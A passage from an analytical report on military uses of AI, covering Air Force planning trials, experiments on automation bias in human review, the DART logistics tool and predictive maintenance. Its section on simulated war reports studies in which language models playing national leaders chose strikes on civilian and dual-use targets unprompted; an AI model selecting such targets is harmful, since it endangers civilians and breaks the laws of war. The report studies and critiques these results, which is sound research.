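In May 2026 the service linked the tasks of all three trials in a larger experiment called MASH, in which one company's tool passed its output to another's. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, writes that airmen and members of the Space Force acted as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement helps developers improve software quickly but is poorly suited to independent evaluation. One captain said that his team completed five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund described only early trends in DefenseScoop's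 *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, because the analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers a later round, in which a member of the Space Force headed the operational crew, but also gives no figures for speed or viability.

Linking tools makes the missing viability figures more important, because errors accumulate. According to Ohlund, drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If software handled all 13 steps, with an independent 97 percent chance of getting each one right, about 67 percent of the finished plans would be free of errors (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67). Ohlund says none of the tools in the third trial was ready for operational use.

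### Half an hour of checking

Claude expects that a person will have to confirm that machine-generated plans are viable "for the foreseeable future". Suppose that software drafts ten plans in ten seconds and an officer needs three minutes to check each one for factors such as range, fuel, weather and nearby civilians. Checking all ten would take half an hour. Adding a second officer would save 15 minutes, far more than the nine seconds saved by making the software ten times as fast.

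In general, if drafting takes *g*, the officers check *n* plans at *r* minutes each and *k* of them work in parallel, the total time is

*T* = *g* + *nr* ÷ *k*.

The table uses drafting times and output from the second trial where possible. The three minutes of checking are an assumption, and one officer does all the checking.

| Procedure | Drafting | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff drafts 3 plans, officer checks all | 16 min | 9 min | 25 min |
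| Software drafts 10, officer checks all | 10 s | 30 min | 30 min |
| Software drafts 10, officer checks the top 3 | 10 s | 9 min | 9 min |
| Software drafts 300, officer checks all | 3 min | 15 h | 15 h |

The 300 plans in the last row are the average per problem, from 6,000 solutions to 20 problems. Nobody would read them all, so in practice the software's ranking determines which plans a person sees, as it did with the scores in Gaza.

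Checking only the top three plans is by far the fastest procedure, and it works well if plans fail for unrelated reasons. If 70 percent of plans are viable, the chance that all three fail is then 0.3³, or under 3 percent. But if the tool has overlooked the cloud, all three may rely on the same useless sensor, and asking for seven more plans would not help.

An officer who has only ten minutes to check ten plans will miss more flaws. If three of the ten plans are flawed and a three-minute check catches two of them, one flawed plan remains among the eight approved. If a one-minute check catches only one, two remain among nine, nearly double the share. Automation bias could make this worse, and Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors of the kind Claude described take more expertise to correct than blatant ones.

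A bottleneck in checking plans is still worth accepting if the software removes a worse one in thinking of them. Crews in the trials had trouble coming up with options at all, especially ones that used ships or satellites. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically send a reconnaissance plane to investigate something, when a space-based sensor might do it without endangering a crew. Software that adds one good idea of this sort may justify several minutes of checking, but not if it only adds another 299 variants of the same strike.

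### Language models in a simulated war

A viable plan is one that would work, but it can still be unlawful, and the published DASH results do not cover lawfulness separately. Drinkall, at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied which targets language models select when free to choose.

Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. He set equal numbers of runs in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each run, copies of one model played the leaders of six unnamed countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each leader explained its reasoning and picked up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Another model then summarised the results and began the next turn.

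Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians and may be lawful to attack, depending on the circumstances. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths based on the average of three real incidents, from 5 for a bridge to 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential area. He then used four measures:

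- the average number of strikes on civilian targets per run;
- the average number of strikes on dual-use targets per run;
- the average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike;
- the expected deaths from the worst single strike in each run, averaged over the runs.

If a run contained strikes on a bridge (5 civilian deaths), two power stations (10 each) and a hospital (210), the average would be about 59 and the worst strike 210. The average does not account for the number of strikes, so twenty attacks on bridges would kill 100 civilians but score only 5, while a single attack on a railway station would kill 30 and score 30.

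| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two in three | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one in three | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one in six | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models chose some civilian targets. LLaMA did so significantly more often than Gemini, but the differences in dual-use strikes were small enough to be due to chance. The region made little difference, except that Gemini and LLaMA struck fewer dual-use targets in the South China Sea. Strikes became deadlier as the wars went on, with expected deaths per strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

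In runs with at least one civilian strike, each model averaged roughly five. So the models differed mainly in how often they began to attack civilians. The similarity in averages is tentative, because Gemini had only about five such runs.

These rates are lower than random choice would produce. Six leaders taking up to three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions per run. If they chose at random from the list, they would hit about 42 civilian targets, so the models were clearly avoiding such targets most of the time. This suggests a reluctance that sometimes fails rather than indifference.

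Drinkall acknowledges the study's limits. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and he did not test how much different instructions would change the results. The simulation left out random events and uncertain information. It also had no human players for comparison, so it is unclear whether officers given the same options would have done better. The models played national leaders at war with copies of themselves, which is very different from drafting a plan for a staff under fixed rules of engagement. The results therefore show that models can propose unlawful attacks, but cannot be used to estimate how often a planning tool would do so.

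The method comes from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who used eight simulated countries to measure how readily language models escalate a crisis. The models they tested are now out of date, and the three that Drinkall tested are becoming so. A 2026 study by Payne, which Park and colleagues cite, put more recent models in the roles of rival leaders, but in nuclear crises. Nobody appears to have repeated the target-choice test on models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether these models would choose civilian targets less often.

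### Whether filters would catch the bad plans

Supporters of planning software can reply that no headquarters would let an unconstrained language model choose from a list that includes refugee camps. In their view, developers would add hard constraints and officers would review the output.

The case for constraints is good. In Drinkall's simulation, deleting five actions would have prevented every strike on a civilian target. In the second DASH trial, Ohlund says, one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90. This estimate was made afterwards but is plausible, because a rule such as "no infrared weapons through cloud" is easy to write once somebody has noticed the problem. The third trial is also consistent with this case, since the organisers watched for invented content and observed none, and basing a tool's answers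 on clean, verified data is a known way to prevent it.

However, a constraint works only if the data describes the target correctly. A ban on striking schools would not have protected the one in Minab, which the database listed as a military site. A ban on civilian targets would also have allowed all of the 15 to 17 dual-use strikes in an average simulated war. Some of those strikes might have been lawful, but deciding which ones requires judging proportionality, which nobody can reduce to a list. Other researchers have tested whether models refuse openly unlawful orders, but Drinkall argues that such tests miss what models do over a long series of decisions when nobody has given an unlawful order.

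There is much less evidence that staff review catches errors. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third trial, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point, so at least one officer noticed that plans were incomplete and did not accept them as they were. Claude and Ohlund both insist that people must make the final decision, but this policy does not show that people catch the errors. The DASH releases report how fast crews worked and how many valid solutions they had, but not how many flawed machine plans they approved. The Air Force could measure this in the next trial by mixing a known number of flawed plans with good ones and counting how many of the flawed plans crews approve.

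## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes: experiments on human review

Researchers have already run the kind of test the Air Force could add to its trials, though with simpler tasks. They give participants advice that is sometimes wrong and record how often the participants follow it. The results are relevant to every advisory system described so far, because human approval is the safeguard armed forces name most often for each.

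A reviewer may follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or reject its advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst accepts a label that calls a lorry a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert, as when nobody looks at a launcher that the software missed. Researchers link automation bias to the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and algorithm aversion to the cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A later section covers both accidents.

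### Why reviewers defer

Checking a machine's output takes longer than clicking to accept it, so a hurried reviewer will tend to accept. A machine's good record has a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Somebody who has found nothing wrong in 200 checks will probably look less closely at the next one.

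Relying on the same data causes failures that resemble automation bias but have little to do with psychology. The reviewers of the Minab school all started from the same outdated record, so even a reviewer who distrusted every machine could have made the same mistake. More scepticism helps only if reviewers have another source to check.

Blame may also influence reviewers. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. In an office that approves most recommendations, overruling one is more noticeable than approving it. An officer who wrongly overrules the software has to explain her decision, while one who approves a bad recommendation can say she followed the software. The incentive might be reversed for a strike, where approval is the action that kills someone. But Wood and colleagues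 note a common worry that decision support also strengthens action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. The experiments below did not measure blame, so its effect on reviewers remains a plausible guess.

### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in a journal in 2024, reports the largest of these experiments. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden. Participants learned to distinguish their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each.

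In most rounds an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether its identification was correct.

Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, they changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft. The estimated chance of a change also varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about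 a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

These percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so the reliance they measure is not always a mistake. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because on average they had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than tossing a coin.

### Cadets compared with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do such a task, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The later study with Samotin tested this assumption by giving the same experiment, in May 2025, to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The researchers had invited 529 cadets and offered a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets who took part with the 702 people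 in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, and counted only rounds with advice from an algorithm. Across these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

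The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds in both groups, and concludes that people are much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. This conclusion looks doubtful because the count of "aversion" appears to include people who already had the right answer. The civilian total of 1,592 rounds is about the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice. If half of the advice was right, as the random design implies, the civilians switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times. For the cadets, the figures were about 29 and 20. On this reading, changing their minds made the civilians less accurate overall and may have made the cadets more accurate, though the cadets' numbers are too small to be sure.

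Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, against 52 percent for the civilians. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for AI knowledge and practice scores. However, the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, and cadets may try harder at identifying enemy aircraft.

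The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, whereas the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Both advisers were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the description misled anyone who relied on it, although relying more on a well-tested system is sensible in service. Telling reviewers that a system has passed its tests helps them only if the tests resemble the conditions in which they use it.

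So lay participants are a poor substitute even for cadets, at least for estimating how often people accept wrong advice. Cadets are an imperfect substitute for crews who have used one system for months, though experience may not protect those crews from error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical paper, describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, but also a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. The aircraft experiment could not detect such errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

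The aircraft advice was also wrong about half of the time. If a system in service is wrong once in twenty cases, its users have less reason to suspect it. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that they would miss a larger share of its errors, so the cadets' 8.3 percent may well be too optimistic for a busy headquarters.

### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested people who could not check the advice. The first experiment had 135 students, and the second had 423 American adults, who took part online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

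A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously. The robot had also warned them that it could make mistakes. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was right.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
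| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications reversed when it agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell by 18 and 24 percentage points, but only in the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed, so the loss over all rounds was roughly 9 and 12 points. The robot's appearance made little difference, which is relevant to military software because it usually has no face. In the online experiment, participants reversed 67.9 percent of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

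Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, and its results justify the term, but it was more reasonable from the participants' point of view. Those who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence at about 49 or 50 out of 100, compared with 66 or 67 for those who did not. The online group also rated the robot as more capable than themselves.

The participants' one clue was how often they disagreed with the machine. If a person is right with probability *p* and a machine with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they disagree in *p* + *q* − 2*pq* of yes-or-no cases. This equals one half only if *p* or *q* is one half, meaning that at least one of them is guessing. Many participants seem to have concluded that they were the ones guessing, although twelve rounds were too few to be certain.

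Participants in both experiments were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. The advice therefore persuaded them to hold fire more easily than it persuaded them to kill, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers emphasize that their task does not resemble military procedure and was not especially stressful, and they recommend repeating the work with trained personnel.

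### What senior officers say they trust

Research on serving officers mostly measures their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior command. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. Each officer read nine descriptions of an invented AI system in a major war and rated their trust in it. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the system's purpose and precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths.

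Officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when people kept some control or international rules applied. Lushenko argues that these distinctions contradict the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines.

The survey results show that officers have discerning opinions, but a survey of trust cannot establish whether the same officers would notice a wrong answer at three in the morning. The officers place most trust in very accurate systems, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that users of such systems are especially likely to miss errors.

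### Remedies that researchers have tried

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. The aircraft and robot experiments both did this, and participants still often switched to the machine's answer. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the results do not show how much the precaution helped. An analyst who opens a picture with a yellow box already drawn on it sees the machine's answer before forming their own.

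Holbrook and colleagues propose two other measures: making people pause to think before they see the advice, and showing the advice only on request. Both are examples of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people have to think instead of reacting. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance when people planned healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues did not test cognitive forcing on their own task, and a pause is a bigger drawback when a missile launcher is about to drive away.

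Explanations of an AI system's output have a mixed record in helping people catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs lead users to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "vehicle matches launcher profile" may reassure an analyst without giving her anything to check. A link to the radar track would at least let her look for evidence that contradicts the match.

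### When a review improves accuracy

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make the final decisions worse. Suppose that a machine is right with probability *a* in a yes-or-no task. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct answers. The final accuracy is

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

With *a* = 0.90, *c* = 0.30 and *w* = 0.05, this gives 0.885, which is worse than no review. In 1,000 cases the machine makes 100 errors, of which the reviewer corrects 30. But the reviewer also spoils 45 of the 900 correct answers. A review raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, so that

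*c* ÷ *w* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

For a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, *c* must be more than nine times *w*. The table shows other cases, all with invented values.

| Machine's accuracy (*a*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct answers overturned (*w*) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.885 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.905 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.942 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.755 |
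| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.976 |

The reviewer in the first row lowers the accuracy of a good machine, but the same reviewer in the fourth row raises the accuracy of a mediocre one by more than five points. In the last row, a careful reviewer makes an excellent machine slightly less accurate. It therefore makes sense to use reviewers mainly for cases where the software is weak, such as pictures taken in fog.

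The formula also shows when automation bias does harm. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's. When the two disagree, the reviewer keeps their own original answer in a fixed share *k* of cases, regardless of who is right. Then *c* = *kp* and *w* = *k*(1 − *p*). The share *k* cancels out of the condition above, so the review helps only if *p* > *a*.

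A reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad therefore improves the result only if they are more accurate than the machine. If the machine is more accurate, the reviewer makes the result worse, and does less harm by deferring more often. The students in the robot experiment were right 72 percent of the time on their own and kept their answer in about 42 percent of disagreements. If they had done the same with a robot that was right 90 percent of the time, their final accuracy would have been about 83 percent, which is higher than they achieved alone but lower than the robot's.

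A less accurate reviewer can still help by recognising *which* of the machine's answers are wrong. That usually requires evidence the machine did not use, such as a second sensor or a phone call to someone nearby. If the reviewer and the machine rely on the same record, *c* will be close to zero for any error in it, however conscientious the reviewer is.

### What else a review is for

A defender of human approval can reply that accuracy is not its only purpose, partly because some errors are worse than others. If the 1,000 cases were proposed strikes, the reviewer who lowered accuracy to 0.885 would have prevented 30 wrongful strikes and blocked 45 justified ones. That review would be worthwhile to a commander who considers a wrongful strike more than one and a half times as bad as a blocked justified one.

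The law also requires judgements that go beyond labelling a target correctly. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre points out that precision helps forces comply with the legal requirement of distinction but is not the same thing. Even if software identifies a launcher perfectly, somebody must still judge whether destroying it would cause excessive civilian harm. There may be no known correct answer to score that decision against.

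People may also defer less to machines on ethical questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted whether a machine could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons. But this evidence comes from how people explained their choices, and someone who expresses distrust of a machine can still be swayed by it.

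Approval also assigns responsibility by identifying a person who must answer for the strike. This argument for review is strong if that person had the time, evidence and authority to refuse, but much weaker for reviews like the 20-second checks reported from Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports probably misdescribed those checks. They add that if, under standing procedures, staff must trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors stem from senior leaders' decisions rather than the operator's automation bias.

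## Planning transport and repairs: from DART to the Iran war of 2026

Since the Gulf War of 1991, American transport planners have used software to advise them on which aircraft, ships and trucks can carry which loads, and when. Other software predicts which parts of the aircraft, ships and trucks will soon break. Mistakes in this work are usually easier to discover than a wrong target, because the people waiting for a load notice when it doesn't arrive on time.

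When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began moving forces to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield. Hedberg (2002) credits Ted Kral, a programme manager at the technology company BBN, with the idea of an AI-based aid for planning the movement of forces from Europe. Developers produced a prototype in about eight weeks, and US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, received it in early 1991. The system became known as the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) documents it for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

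Planners gave DART a list of what each unit had to move and by when. DART estimated whether the available transport could deliver everything on time, so planners could change an impossible plan and test it again.

### Six loads and three aircraft

Suppose a headquarters has six loads to fly to a forward airfield: two armoured vehicles, two loads of ammunition, one of water and a field hospital. It has a large jet and two small propeller aircraft, and each flight carries one load. Any load could go on any aircraft, which gives 3⁶ = 729 assignments. If the order of each aircraft's flights matters too, there are 20,160 schedules. With 60 loads and 30 aircraft, the number of assignments alone has 89 digits. No computer could try them all, so scheduling software uses constraints to discard many plans at once.

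1. Size. The armoured vehicles fit only in the jet. The other four loads can still go on any aircraft, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 assignments.
2. Time. A round trip takes four hours and a crew may work for twelve, so no aircraft can make more than three trips. That leaves 46.
3. Goal. The headquarters wants to finish as early as possible. In six of the 46 assignments, every aircraft makes two trips and the work takes eight hours. All the others take twelve.

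Now a missile craters the forward runway. Flying to the nearest alternative and back takes six hours, so each crew can make only two trips. Only the six assignments that were fastest before still work, and they now take twelve hours. If the alternative runway were too short for the jet, the vehicles could not go by air.

The new plan also has no spare capacity. Before the attack, the headquarters could have lost a small aircraft and still delivered all six loads that day. If it lost one now, it could deliver only four. A planner can see this in a small example, but in a move involving hundreds of aircraft, the planner needs software to find out quickly how close a plan is to failing.

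### Whether DART repaid thirty years of research

DART is best known for the claim that it repaid DARPA's entire 30-year investment in AI within a few months, which Hedberg attributes to Victor Reis, the agency's director at the time. In other versions of the claim, DART repaid all US government spending on AI research, or took until 1995 to break even.

Large savings are plausible. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* gives the cost of a typical mission to the Gulf as $280,000 and the number of missions by August 1991 as more than 25,000, for a total of about $7 billion. A tool that made one mission in twenty unnecessary would have saved $350 million. Whether that would cover the cost of 30 years of AI research depends partly on which research counts as AI.

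But Military Airlift Command ran the airlift and scheduled its flights with a different program, ADANS, which it had developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Savings on the airlift therefore cannot simply be credited to DART. A proper estimate would also require knowing what the move would have cost without DART, which nobody could observe. There seems to be no independent audit of the claim, and Reis led the agency that had paid for the research, so his statement is best treated as an informed opinion from an interested party.

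DART did not make planning permanently fast. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that airlift planners still needed days to do the calculations properly, or hours if they were very fast, and relied heavily on estimates. The article was about DEFCON AI, which sells planning software and had received $7.5 million in government contracts, so it may overstate the problem. But the head of Air Mobility Command had asked for help with the problem.

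### The wartime tools of Transportation Command

In the 2026 war with Iran, transport planners had to find alternatives on a much larger scale. Iran attacked American bases and held up shipping near the Strait of Hormuz. *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the Navy lost access to fuel installations in the Middle East and had to rethink how it supplied ships at sea.

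General Randall Reed, who heads Transportation Command, said the command rerouted aircraft through other airfields and stored its fuel in more places. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) reports that he never plans around "a single point of success". In the example above, that would mean keeping an aircraft or an airfield in reserve even though the fastest schedule doesn't need it.

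The command also changed how it developed software during the war. Its data scientists and engineers moved from a separate building to the operations floor, where they sat beside the staff for the first time (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Staff brought them problems, and they had 24 hours to deliver a first working version. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, says they produced about 33 applications in the first two weeks. The applications run on the Maven platform, which Reed told DefenseScoop was "not the end-all, be-all".

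One tool searched hundreds of pages of incoming diplomatic cables for the command's political adviser and summarised those likely to affect transport, such as cables about access to bases or restrictions on flying over a country. Another drew on records of aircraft movements and cargo. Each morning Reed could ask it what had happened in the past 24 hours and receive a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Samuelson says that preparing such a summary used to take four or five people several hours.

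These are the command's own figures, all from one interview, and no outside body appears to have checked them. The figure of 33 is a count of prototypes, and Samuelson says some are still in use, but not how many. The bot takes 15 seconds to answer a question from data the platform has already collected, whereas the earlier hours were spent putting the information together. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of the whole data system, not just of the bot. Samuelson gave no error rate.

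The Pentagon is short of people who could check its use of AI. By February 2026, its office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

A clerk could test the movement report by counting one day's late flights by hand and comparing the totals. The cable summaries are harder to check because, like the summaries on GenAI.mil, they may leave out something important. If one omits that a country is closing its airspace from midnight, planners may not find out until a controller turns an aircraft back. Checking each planned route against an official list of permissions would catch the mistake earlier.

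### Replacing parts before they fail

Transport schedules depend on aircraft being fit to fly. The US military spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining its weapon systems, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO. The report illustrates three approaches to maintenance with a vehicle tyre. Under reactive maintenance, mechanics replace the tyre after it bursts. Under preventive maintenance, they replace it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Under predictive maintenance, they use sensor data and past records to replace it shortly before it would fail.

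For a helicopter gearbox, a predictive system might work as follows.

1. Sensors record vibration, temperature and hours of use.
2. Software compares the readings with the histories of similar gearboxes, including some that failed.
3. It estimates the probability *p* that this one will fail before the next inspection.
4. If *p* is above a threshold, the software prompts a mechanic to replace the gearbox.

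Somebody has to choose the threshold. If early replacement costs *E* and a failure costs *F*, replacing the part pays when *pF* > *E*, or

*p* > *E* ÷ *F*.

If replacing a gearbox early costs $10,000 and a failure costs $100,000, the threshold should be 10 percent. The table applies several thresholds to an invented fleet with 1,000 gearboxes, 50 of which would fail before the next inspection.

| Threshold | Replaced early | Needless replacements | Missed failures | Total cost |
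|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early replacement | 0 | 0 | 50 | $5.0 million |
| 50% | 30 | 12 | 32 | $3.5 million |
| 20% | 80 | 47 | 17 | $2.5 million |
| 10% | 160 | 115 | 5 | $2.1 million |
| 2% | 260 | 212 | 2 | $2.8 million |

The cheapest policy looks wasteful to the people who carry it out, because 72 percent of the gearboxes they remove at the 10 percent threshold would have lasted until the next inspection. One airline told GAO that more than 95 percent of its prompts were valid, but with the same sensors and data, raising the share of valid prompts means raising the threshold and missing more failures.

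Mechanics who keep removing working parts may stop trusting the software. When the Navy first tried predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. They acted on the prompts more often in a second trial, after developers had corrected the algorithms and trainers had explained the method. Explaining the method helps because even when an algorithm is correct, most of the replacements it recommends can be unnecessary.

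The costs also determine where prediction is useful. If a gearbox failure would destroy a helicopter and cost $10 million, the threshold for replacing a gearbox falls to 0.1 percent. In the invented fleet, even the 740 safest gearboxes have an average risk of about 0.3 percent. Mechanics would therefore do better to replace all 1,000 on a fixed schedule, unless the sensors could identify safe ones much more reliably. Officials told GAO that it was especially important to keep doing the preventive work that safety depends on.

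The stock of spares also limits how many failures prediction can prevent. If the store holds only 80 gearboxes, mechanics can replace the 80 riskiest and will miss 17 failures, whatever threshold the software recommends. When GAO visited, the Air Force had no additional spare parts to support predictive maintenance on its KC-135 tankers.

### What the auditors found

The Pentagon first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services had trials on some systems but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

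The services reported some impressive results. Sensors on an Apache attack helicopter detected a gearbox fault that might have caused a failure within hours. The Army says predictive maintenance helped it avoid four serious aircraft accidents, and claims to have avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years. The Marine Corps reported 32 percent less downtime for its amphibious assault vehicles after 18 months. Other results were modest. The Air Force eliminated 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance on eight C-5 cargo aircraft in just under two years, or a little over five hours per aircraft per year, though it valued the saving at $1.2 million.

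None of these results proves that prediction caused the improvement. Army aviation officials told GAO that they lacked the measures and historical data to show cause and effect. Early replacement adds to the difficulty, because once a mechanic has removed a gearbox, nobody can observe when it would have failed, although an inspection may reveal a crack. The services could learn more by comparing units that receive the prompts with similar units that do not.

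GAO made 16 recommendations, and by January 2026 it counted nine as implemented. Most of the progress was in appointing responsible offices and writing plans. Eight of the recommendations were for the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force to set measurable goals and monitor results, and only the Navy had completed its two. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) had also called for a way to see what projects and tools existed.

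The Air Force already uses forecasting software on the engines of T-38 trainers and C-130 transports, but most of its AI maintenance work is still experimentation or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who is responsible for bombers, said that turning old maintenance data into reliable insights is "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice", but he expects AI tools for the B-52 within a year.

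Readiness has meanwhile remained poor. GAO (2026) found that the department could not maintain its weapon systems well enough to meet its goals on land, at sea or in the air. The F-35 fighter, for example, could fly at least one of its missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal 2021 but 44 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), an account of GAO's June report. Officials blamed delayed software, scarce parts and corrosion for some of the latest fall. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, identified 48 parts, including canopies, that suppliers cannot make enough of.

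These figures show that prediction leaves much unsolved, although readiness might have been worse without it. A forecast that a canopy will need replacing is useful only if it comes early enough for somebody to make a new one. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) describes a tool called Monument that estimates which parts would improve readiness most for the money, and another tool, still in development, for finding suppliers. But Patrick Kelleher, the official in charge of readiness, said that the department also lacks people to do the repairs and that there is "no short-term fix".

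### Wrong stock figures and wrong priorities

Many errors in transport and repair can be reversed. For instance, a sound gearbox removed by mistake can go back into store. A wrong stock figure is more dangerous because the unit may run out of supplies before anyone notices the error.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examines the supply of artillery ammunition. Maven has sped up the assignment of targets to guns, so the guns may run out of shells sooner. Units report their stocks and expected needs for up to 72 hours ahead, but these reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Much of the other data that software would need is in local spreadsheets and slides. Parcel companies already solve similar scheduling problems every day, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard access to data as a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

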